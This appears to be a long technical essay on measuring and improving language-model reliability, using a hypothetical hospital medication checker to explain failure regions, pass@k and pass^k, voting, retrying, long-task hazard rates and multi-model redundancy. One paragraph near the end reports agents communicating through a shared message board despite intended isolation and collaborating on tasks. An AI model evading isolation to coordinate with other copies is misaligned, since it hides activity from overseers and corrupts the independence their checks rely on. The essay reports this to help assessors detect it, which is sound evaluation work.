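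The two studies also examined different failures. Kim and colleagues asked easy questions and used voting to remove much of the variation between runs. Hägele and colleagues included much harder tasks and kept that variation because they wanted to measure it. A checker that reasons at length about a difficult order could show both effects. A phrase such as "CKD 4" could make failure more likely, and the random draws could determine whether it happens in a given run.

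### Failure regions

The idea that failures cluster long predates language models. The inputs on which one fault makes a program fail often lie close together, in what software engineers call a failure region. Bishop found that all 30 faults examined in the reactor programs produced connected regions. The programs were simple, and many of the faults were large ones that the developers had already found, so subtler faults in bigger programs may behave differently.

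When one of these faults depended on a single input value, its failure region stretched across the whole range of the other values. Qwen's failures on the sugar problem have a similar shape, since most of them involve one cup of water, and the woman's name and the drink hardly matter. Unlike the regions of those faults, a model's failure region may contain inputs that fail only some of the time, and it need not follow numerical order. On gpt-oss's problem, 2/7 accounted for 82% of the failures, and the other 30 fractions, including those closest to it in size, accounted for the remaining 18%.

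Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, observed that faults often cause failures only in special cases. Their proposed defence rewrites the input in logically equivalent forms, runs the same program on each and chooses the output by a vote or an acceptance test. Knight, Ammann and Santos, in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, treated unexpected differences between the outputs as a sign of error. Testing a language model with paraphrases uses the same principle. It can reveal order C's failures, because some wordings avoid the trigger, but it can't reveal failures on an order that the model gets wrong in every form.

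Bishop also pointed out that when the inputs are close to a failure region, a small shift in the operational profile can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose a new kidney specialist joins the hospital and always writes "CKD 4", which raises the share of orders with the abbreviation from 1% to 5%. The improved checker's failure rate rises from 0.2% to 1%. The extra failures also cluster on the days when the specialist is on duty.

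## What pass@k and pass^k show

Developers rarely publish a failure rate for each input. When they run a test several times, they usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An assessor can calculate both from the repeated runs used to estimate p(x) and use them to judge how many of a model's failures are persistent.

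### Definitions and estimators

If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail on input x with probability p(x)^k, and all k succeed with probability (1 − p(x))^k. Averaging over the inputs gives

pass@k = 1 − E[p^k]

pass^k = E[(1 − p)^k].

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate, which is 94.8% for the medication checker. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

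The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Earlier researchers had generated exactly k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any program passed its unit tests, which run the code and check the output. That estimate varies a lot by chance. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

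1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and gave the matching estimate, C(c, k)/C(n, k), which is the share of sets in which every run succeeds.

If an order fails in 6 of 20 runs, c is 14, and the estimates are 92.1% for pass@2 and 47.9% for pass^2. The pair counting used to split the variance is the case k = 2.

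Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate. With five runs of an order whose failure probability p(x) is 0.30, the estimate of pass@2 averages 86.8%, when the true value is 91%. The same method overestimates pass^2, giving an average of 53.2% instead of 49%.

### Reading the two curves

The table compares the medication checker with an imaginary checker that has the same average failure rate but a 0.052 probability of failing on each order.

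| k | pass@k, medication checker | pass@k, equal rates | pass^k, medication checker | pass^k, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 98.4% | over 99.9% | 86.9% | 76.6% |
| 10 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 81.6% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 73.6% | 34.4% |

A pass@k curve that levels off below 100% points to persistent failures. The checker's curve reaches 98% within three attempts because the model soon gets the orders with a p(x) of 0.30 right at least once. It then rises slowly because the 2% of orders with a p(x) of 0.95 rarely succeed. If those orders failed every time, the curve would never rise above 98%.

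A pass^k curve that falls more slowly than the average failure rate predicts shows that failures are concentrated on certain inputs. Here pass^10 is 82%, but it would be 59% if every order failed at the average rate of 5.2%. The concentrated failures need not be persistent. A model that failed half the time on 10.4% of orders and never on the rest would have the same average rate, with a pass^10 of 90% and a pass@10 of over 99.9%. An assessor needs both curves to tell whether concentrated failures are persistent or intermittent.

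The 82% describes ten runs of the same order, but it is also easy to misread as the chance that the checker gets the next ten orders right. That chance is 0.948^10, or 59%, if the ten orders are drawn independently from the operational profile.

### Power laws from repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured pass@k with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% in one attempt to 56% in 250. For most models and tasks, the curves roughly followed

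log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, and it approaches 100% slowly.

A slow approach is surprising because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 1 in 1,024. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that individual problems follow this exponential pattern. The power law appears only in the average across problems, because some are far harder than others.

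If the success probabilities in a test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99. The model solves the easy problems early, and those that remain are ones it almost never gets right. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, for large k, −log(pass@k) shrinks in proportion to k^−β if the density of s, the success probability on one attempt, is proportional to s^(β − 1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The even spread is the case β = 1. A smaller β means that there are more problems the model hardly ever solves and that pass@k rises more slowly.

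At large k, the pass@k curve therefore depends almost entirely on inputs close to persistent failure, which are the ones a test measures least well. With n runs per problem, an assessor cannot measure success probabilities between 0 and 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to all the success counts and calculate the curve from it. On synthetic data, this predicted the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. But any forecast far beyond n attempts still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution below 1/n.

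### pass^k on agent benchmarks

Benchmarks for agents (models that act through software tools) often report pass^k because a customer needs the task done properly every time. In the original *τ-bench* tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail customer-service tasks in one attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the failures were heavily concentrated in certain tasks.

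*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether each attempt left the company's database in exactly the right state. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the share of each model's failures that came from tasks it never completed.

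| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed all 20 times | Tasks completed at least once | Failures from tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but most of GPT-6 Astra's failures look persistent and most of Kimi-K3's are intermittent. Retrying could fix many of Kimi-K3's failures if there were a way to recognize a correct result, but it would do little for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the failures that look intermittent may be caused by the wording of the customer's replies, because another language model played the customer and phrased them differently from run to run.

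The published pass^20 figures differ slightly from those in the table because Li and colleagues used a simpler but biased estimate. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to compare. For Kimi-K3, the biased estimate is 17.6% and the unbiased estimate is 13.4%.

Strong models show a wide gap between the two measures even with three attempts. On 17 scientific programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%. The gap can also widen as a model improves. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a pass@3 of 80.8% and a pass^3 of 70.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 91.3% and 75.2% for its successor, Opus 4.8. The newer model scored higher on both measures, but the gap grew from 10 points to 16. An assessor should therefore compare models by their scores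 rather than by the gap between them.

A stable overall score doesn't guarantee stable behavior either. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar software projects, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more between runs than any other model's, but its overall score was the most stable because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

A low pass^k alone does not show that failures are persistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports a pass^3 of zero for 11 of 13 agents on one class of task and concludes that the failures recur across attempts. But an agent that completed each task in two of its three attempts would also score zero. A pass@3 near zero would be much stronger evidence of persistent failure.

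### The debate over reinforcement learning

Developers train many reasoning models on problems that a program can grade, adjusting the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared such models with the base models they started from. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve at all.

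Suppose the supplier retrains the medication checker and an assessor compares the two versions. In the new version, p(x) falls from 0.30 to 0.02 on three-quarters of the middle group and rises to 1 on the remaining quarter. The average failure rate improves from 5.2% to 4.9%, and pass^10 from 82% to 86%. But pass@10 drops from 98.8% to 96.8%, because 2% of all orders now fail every time instead of intermittently.

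*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes parts of the finding because pass@k counts correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. When both the reasoning and the answer had to be right, training helped at every k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. For 24 of 25 school mathematics questions that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution. Guessing therefore cannot explain all of the base models' advantage, at least on easier questions.

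The statistics are a more serious weakness. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) re-examined nine trained models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result lost its support after a correction for testing several models. The length limits also distorted the comparison. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's answers but only 12% of the answers from the model trained from it. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall behind their base model, at between 11 and 63 attempts. Two larger models showed no statistically supported loss.

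When the loss was real, it came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which training had made the model repeat the same wrong answer. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Training can also make previously unsolved problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a model became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but a larger number stopped being solvable as training continued, so the total did not show the gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that ordinary training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, and argues for giving the model outside help on such problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) found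 that, across 20 released models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points to the average score. The other gains came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often.

The evidence best supports the view that this kind of training mostly turns intermittent failures into reliable successes, but in some models turns a small minority of them into persistent failures. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and from mathematics, science and programming problems. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model would ever solve it with unlimited attempts, and almost every problem meets that standard under ordinary softmax sampling.

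### Lucky guesses and imperfect checkers

Pass@k is almost useless for the medication checker's verdicts because there are only two possible answers, so guessing scores highly. Tossing a coin to choose between "accept" and "flag" would give at least one right verdict in ten tries 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the checker. The coin's pass^10 would be 0.1%. The checker's pass@k score is therefore no evidence of competence, though an assessor can use the shape of its pass@k curve to look for persistent failures.

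Even when answers are hard to guess, a high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on a mathematics benchmark rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried several methods for choosing one final answer, and the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on what retrying can achieve. Suppose the hospital's software reruns the model until a separate program accepts the verdict. If that program accepts correct verdicts with probability a and wrong ones with probability f, the final verdict on order x is correct with probability

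(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pf).

With a = 1 and f = 0.1, this is 99.9% for orders with a p(x) of 0.01, 95.9% for those at 0.30 and 34% for those at 0.95. The overall failure rate falls from 5.2% to 1.7%, and further retries cannot reduce it, even though pass@k keeps rising towards 100%. The calculation also assumes that the program judges each attempt independently, but a program that always accepts a particular mistake offers no protection against it.

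Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming problems. They let a model retry until its program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on it. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the first set and fail the second, and some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried. When they assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models and high penalties.

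*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. The two findings are compatible because a strong model's mistakes can be both rarer and harder to detect. Suppose every right answer passes. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, about 17% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 15% of its wrong answers pass, about 3.6% of its accepted answers are wrong. The hospital should still remeasure the program's error rates whenever it changes the model, as the paper recommends.

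### Failures that only look persistent

With few runs, an assessor cannot tell a p(x) of 1 from a p(x) of 0.999. An order with a p(x) of 0.999 has a 98% chance of failing all of 20 runs. An assessor would need almost 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one success, as with rare failures. The difference hardly matters for one verdict on one patient, but it does when someone claims that a model cannot do something, or that enough retries would fix the problem.

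Shan Yang re-examined 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved and its base model had failed in all eight attempts. Only 3.5% of these apparent gains held up after more runs or a reading of the solutions. Eight failures are too few to show that the base model can't solve a problem, since a model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 17% chance of failing eight times in a row.

Testing at temperature 0 can mislead in the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong at that setting and its trained version got right. With random sampling, the base model solved each one within 64 attempts.

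Sometimes an apparent model failure comes from a wrong answer key or an unreliable test. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempt each of 128 school mathematics problems 10,000 times. The model never matched the official answer to one problem, and they found that the official answer was wrong. They also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, which makes an unchanged answer look like an intermittent failure. Before reporting a persistent failure of the medication checker, the assessor should ask a pharmacist to confirm the expected verdict.

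### Choosing a measure

pass@k suits work in which a reliable check can reject bad attempts at little cost, such as writing a mathematical proof for a proof-checking program. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt has consequences. The choice can reverse a ranking. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 9.

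The medication checker is like customer service, because a wrong acceptance can reach the patient before anyone reviews it. For orders submitted only once, the average failure rate is enough. pass^k becomes important when the same order is submitted repeatedly, because one wrong acceptance lets the dose through. If a doctor resubmits the kidney patient's overdose unchanged after each flag, the model has a 66% chance of accepting it within three submissions.

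## Retrying and voting with one model

Resubmitting an order until the model accepts it makes the checker less safe, but the hospital's software can also use repetition to repair failures. It can retry, running an order again after something detects a failure. It can also vote, running every order several times and taking the most common verdict. Voting doesn't require detecting the failure, but it helps only on orders that the model usually gets right.

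### Retrying after a detected failure

In conventional software, retrying an operation can succeed after a design fault that only rare conditions trigger, because those conditions may not recur. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, conjectured that most faults left in production software are of this kind. Gray tested this by reading error logs from the spooler, the program that queues print jobs, on fault-tolerant machines made by Tandem Computers. When one spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. Only 1 of 132 software faults made the retry fail too. Gray called such persistent faults Bohrbugs and those that vanish on retry Heisenbugs.

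The figure depends on two conditions. Developers had already removed most of the faults that always recur, through reviews, testing and months or years of use. The processes were also "fail-fast", meaning they checked their inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stopped when something was wrong. A fault that produced an unnoticed wrong result would not be among the 132.

The medication checker meets neither condition. About half of its failures recur on a second run, and a wrong "accept" looks exactly like a right one. The hospital's software can detect a timeout, a garbled answer or a missing verdict, and retrying makes sense for those.

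If a program could always tell whether a verdict was correct, retrying would be far more effective than voting. Five attempts at the kidney patient's order all fail only 0.2% of the time, whereas a majority vote of five gets that order wrong 16% of the time. But such a program would make the model unnecessary, and retrying helps less when the checker sometimes accepts wrong verdicts, as the earlier calculation showed.

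Gray also pointed out that two processors executing the same instructions in lockstep hit any programming mistake together. Two copies of a language model with the same random seed can also fail together, so repeats need fresh random draws.

### Majority voting between two answers

Suppose the software runs an order n times, where n is odd, and takes the majority verdict. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the vote fails with probability

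Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs over every j greater than n/2. For five votes, this is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. Five votes therefore reduce a failure probability of 0.2 to 0.058, but they raise one of 0.6 to 0.68.

As the number of votes grows, the share of runs that fail settles at p. If p is below one half, the wrong verdict eventually loses almost every vote. If p is above one half, it eventually wins almost every vote. The medication checker has orders of both kinds:

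| p(x) | Share of orders | Failure rate, 1 run | 5 votes | 15 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 1% | 0.001% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 8% | 30% | 16.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 95% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 100% |
| All orders | 100% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

No number of votes brings the average failure rate below 2.0%, because the model gets 2% of the orders wrong nearly every time. Those orders account for 37% of the failures with one run, 60% with five votes and 83% with 15.

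Orders with a failure probability p(x) just below one half need many votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard inequality which implies that, for p(x) below one half, the vote fails with probability at most exp(−n(1 − 2p(x))²/2), where n is the number of votes. The exponent shrinks quickly as p(x) approaches one half. An order with a p(x) of 0.45 still fails 35% of the time with 15 votes and about 16% with 101.

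The same paper gives assessors a quick way to decide whether voting is worth trying. With two possible answers, unlimited voting can change the average failure rate by at most 2E[p(1 − p)], twice the chance part of the variance calculated earlier. For the medication checker, this bound is 5.3 percentage points, and the actual change is 3.2. If the chance part were only 0.001, voting could change the failure rate by at most 0.2 points.

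If the verdict is a single token, one run at temperature 0 gives the verdict that would win an unlimited vote, apart from rounding effects, so it reaches the same 2.0% limit with less compute. Voting can help more when the model reasons before its verdict, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the one it produces at temperature 0 may not lead to the most common answer.

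Adding votes can also lower average accuracy. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that accuracy on several language tasks first rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. Suppose each run fails with probability 0.15 on 60% of a test's questions and 0.60 on the other 40%. The overall failure rate is 33% with one run and falls to 29% with five votes, because voting quickly reduces failures on the easier questions. It then rises to 32% with 15 votes and approaches 40% as more are added, because the majority answer to the harder questions becomes increasingly likely to be wrong.

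Instead of using a simple majority, a hospital could flag an order if any of five runs flags it. The kidney patient's overdose would then get through only 0.2% of the time, but a sound order that a single run wrongly flags 1% of the time would be flagged 4.9% of the time. An overdose that the model accepts in 95% of runs would still get through 77% of the time.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Disagreement among the votes is a useful warning of intermittent failure. With five runs per order, the medication checker's votes split on 11.5% of orders, and the majority is wrong on 15% of those. When all five agree, the verdict is wrong only 1.8% of the time. If pharmacists reviewed every split vote and corrected every mistake, 1.6% of all orders would still have wrong verdicts. Nearly all of these would be orders with a p(x) of 0.95, on which all five runs usually give the same wrong verdict,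 so nothing alerts the pharmacist.

On hard questions, strong agreement can be poor evidence of a correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 265,000 answers collected by 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who sampled each question 50 times. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate. When instructed to reason step by step, its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time. These are older models and difficult questions, so 48% is not an estimate for a current model checking medication orders, but the result shows why a hospital should measure how often unanimous verdicts are wrong before letting them bypass a pharmacist.

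Wrong votes can agree without influencing one another. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to estimate how often GPT-4.1 chose each wrong answer to each question, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen when the majority was wrong on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the preferences were allowed to differ between sets of runs, the simulation produced more agreement than was observed. Those differences may come partly from prompt wording, because the people collecting the data wrote their own prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested five open models under one fixed procedure, independent votes reproduced almost all the agreement.

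### Voting over many possible answers

If the hospital asks for a maximum dose instead of a verdict, the model can give many different answers. A plurality vote picks the most common answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. When the model reasons separately before each answer, AI researchers often call this method self-consistency. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-consistency raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points in the study that introduced it.

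The threshold of one half no longer applies, because the correct answer only has to be more common than each individual wrong answer. If the model gives the correct dose in 40% of runs and four different wrong doses in 15% each, the correct dose wins a large enough vote, even though the model is usually wrong. If the correct dose still appears in 40% of runs but a single wrong dose appears in 45%, the wrong dose wins.

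*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured the difference on 500 competition mathematics problems, each with 256 answers from a small Llama model. A single answer was correct about 27% of the time. The correct answer appeared in more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%, because the errors were scattered. Adding votes beyond about 64 did not noticeably improve accuracy. At least one of the 256 answers was correct for 88% of the problems, so on many problems the model produced the right answer but voting did not select it.

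The study also tested whether repeated runs were independent. Across five separate sessions, the model's success rate on each problem varied hardly more than chance would produce. The limit on voting therefore came from the model's consistent tendency to give certain answers, rather than from differences between sessions. A hosted model under changing load might behave differently, so the hospital would need to repeat this test on its own system.

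### Errors over long tasks

Small failure rates matter more when a task has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose an agent uses the medication checker to clear 50 orders for a ward, and one wrong verdict fails the whole job. If the orders are independent draws from the operational profile, the agent finishes without an error only 7% of the time (0.948⁵⁰ ≈ 0.07). A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per step gives a 95% chance of completing 50 steps correctly, but only a 37% chance of completing 1,000.

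Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people took to do them. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it has not failed already. Its chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is then

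2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two.

The formula also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to be more reliable. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of its half-life, and the length for 99% success should be about one-seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated an 80% length of 15 minutes and a half-life of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

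Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). Here λ sets the timescale, and a k below 1 means that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. For AI agents, k was around 0.6. The change matters most for high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, but a k of 0.6 implies it only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the task length it predicts for 99% success is 20 times as long. An assessor should therefore not extrapolate from a 50% success rate to the reliability a hospital needs.

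*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that differences between tasks can produce a falling hazard curve even if agents do not become safer as they proceed. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half, it succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A single constant rate fitted to the 72% figure would predict less than 4% success on ten-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones, although the rate within each task never changes.

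The paper also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. A failure rate measured on single orders may therefore be too low for an agent with 50 orders in its prompt.

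Another objection is that errors cluster at a few key decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues argue against treating every token of an answer as equally risky, and propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k of the n tokens are key decisions with error rate a and the rest have a much lower error rate b. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 10 key decisions with an error rate of 2%, and the other tokens have an error rate of 0.001%. The answer is correct 81% of the time. If the answer doubles in length without any new key decisions, that falls only to 80%, whereas errors spread evenly over the tokens would reduce it to 66%.

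The argument depends on key decisions making up a smaller share of longer answers, and the evidence for this is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays at 9% as answers get longer, the number of key decisions grows in proportion to length, and reliability still decays exponentially, though more slowly. They describe the model as a synthesis of other work and have not fitted it to data. Concentrating extra runs on key decisions is still reasonable, because extra runs help more with a dose calculation than with the sentence that introduces it.

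### A million steps with voting at each one

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how well voting can work under suitable conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

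Each move went to a fresh run of GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt contained only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. The software kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next run.

With two competing answers and a failure probability p below one half, a lead of k votes produces the wrong answer with probability

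pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For a p of 0.001 and a lead of three, this is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The full run had no errors. Without voting, the chance of finishing would be almost zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on complete solutions would not work, because two long solutions would almost never match exactly.

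The calculation assumes that every step has the same failure rate, but some steps were much harder than others. In the first two votes, more steps had two wrong answers than independent errors at a uniform rate would produce. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these coincidences by discarding any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampling again. Long answers were much more likely to be wrong, with error rates on the order of 1 in 1,000 among shorter answers but about 1 in 10 beyond roughly 700 tokens. They had first used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but this kept answers from runs that had already gone wrong.

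One move needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, although disk 2 was on top. Two groups of wrong answers contained the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates. The correct answer won, and further samples confirmed that it was the more common one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt when a particular wording causes errors like these.

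The puzzle is an unusually favorable case. The prompt contained a complete strategy, the steps were similar, and the researchers could estimate the failure rate in advance because they knew every correct move. The model's most common answer was also correct at every step. A single exception would probably have ruined the solution, however large the required lead. For the agent that clears 50 orders, 15 votes per order raise the chance of an error-free job from 7% to 30%. Unlimited votes raise it only to 36%, because each order has a 2% chance of being one the model persistently gets wrong.

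### Actions, explanations and communicating copies

Retrying is safe only if the first attempt had no lasting effect. Gray's design grouped operations into transactions, which either take effect completely or leave the system unchanged, so the computer could undo an incomplete attempt before starting again. An agent cannot undo a dose that an infusion pump has delivered, and if the pump's confirmation gets lost, a retry could deliver a second dose. Gray's systems numbered their messages so that the receiver could recognize duplicates, and a pump could recognize duplicate orders the same way. Voting has to finish before the action, so the runs should only propose a dose, and one program should carry out the winning proposal once.

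Open-ended answers are hard to count as votes. Five runs may all flag an order, two because of the patient's kidneys and three because of an allergy the patient doesn't have. A vote on the verdict would hide this disagreement. Meyerson and colleagues required exact matches, and suggest that in other tasks another model could group answers with the same meaning. That model would make its own mistakes, such as treating recommendations of 50 mg and 500 mg as equivalent. Asking for the drug, dose and reason in separate fields makes the important parts easier to compare.

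The vote calculations assume that the runs cannot see one another's answers. If the other four copies adopt the first one's verdict on the kidney patient's order, the vote is always unanimous and fails 30% of the time instead of 16%. Agents with tools may be able to communicate even when they run in separate sessions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published with METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated through a shared message board although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that some with identical tasks had worked together. An assessor who relies on votes from agents should check which files, caches and network services they share, and search the logs for messages between them.

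## Redundancy with different models

Running the medication checker more times will not fix the 2% of orders it gets wrong nearly every time, because every run uses the same weights. Engineers usually deal with a fault that all copies share by using design diversity, in which separate teams build separate versions to do the same job. Language models seem to make this cheap, since a hospital that could never pay three teams of programmers can send each order to models from three companies and take the majority verdict. The benefit depends on how often those models are wrong about the same order.

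### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, the best-known form of design diversity for software, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. Every program runs on each input, and a voter takes the majority output. If three programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and fail independently, at least two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

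In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only the statistical independence of failures. Their result left open whether voting among dependent versions is still worth the cost.

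Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language models that write, run and correct programs on their own. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 trial cases. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

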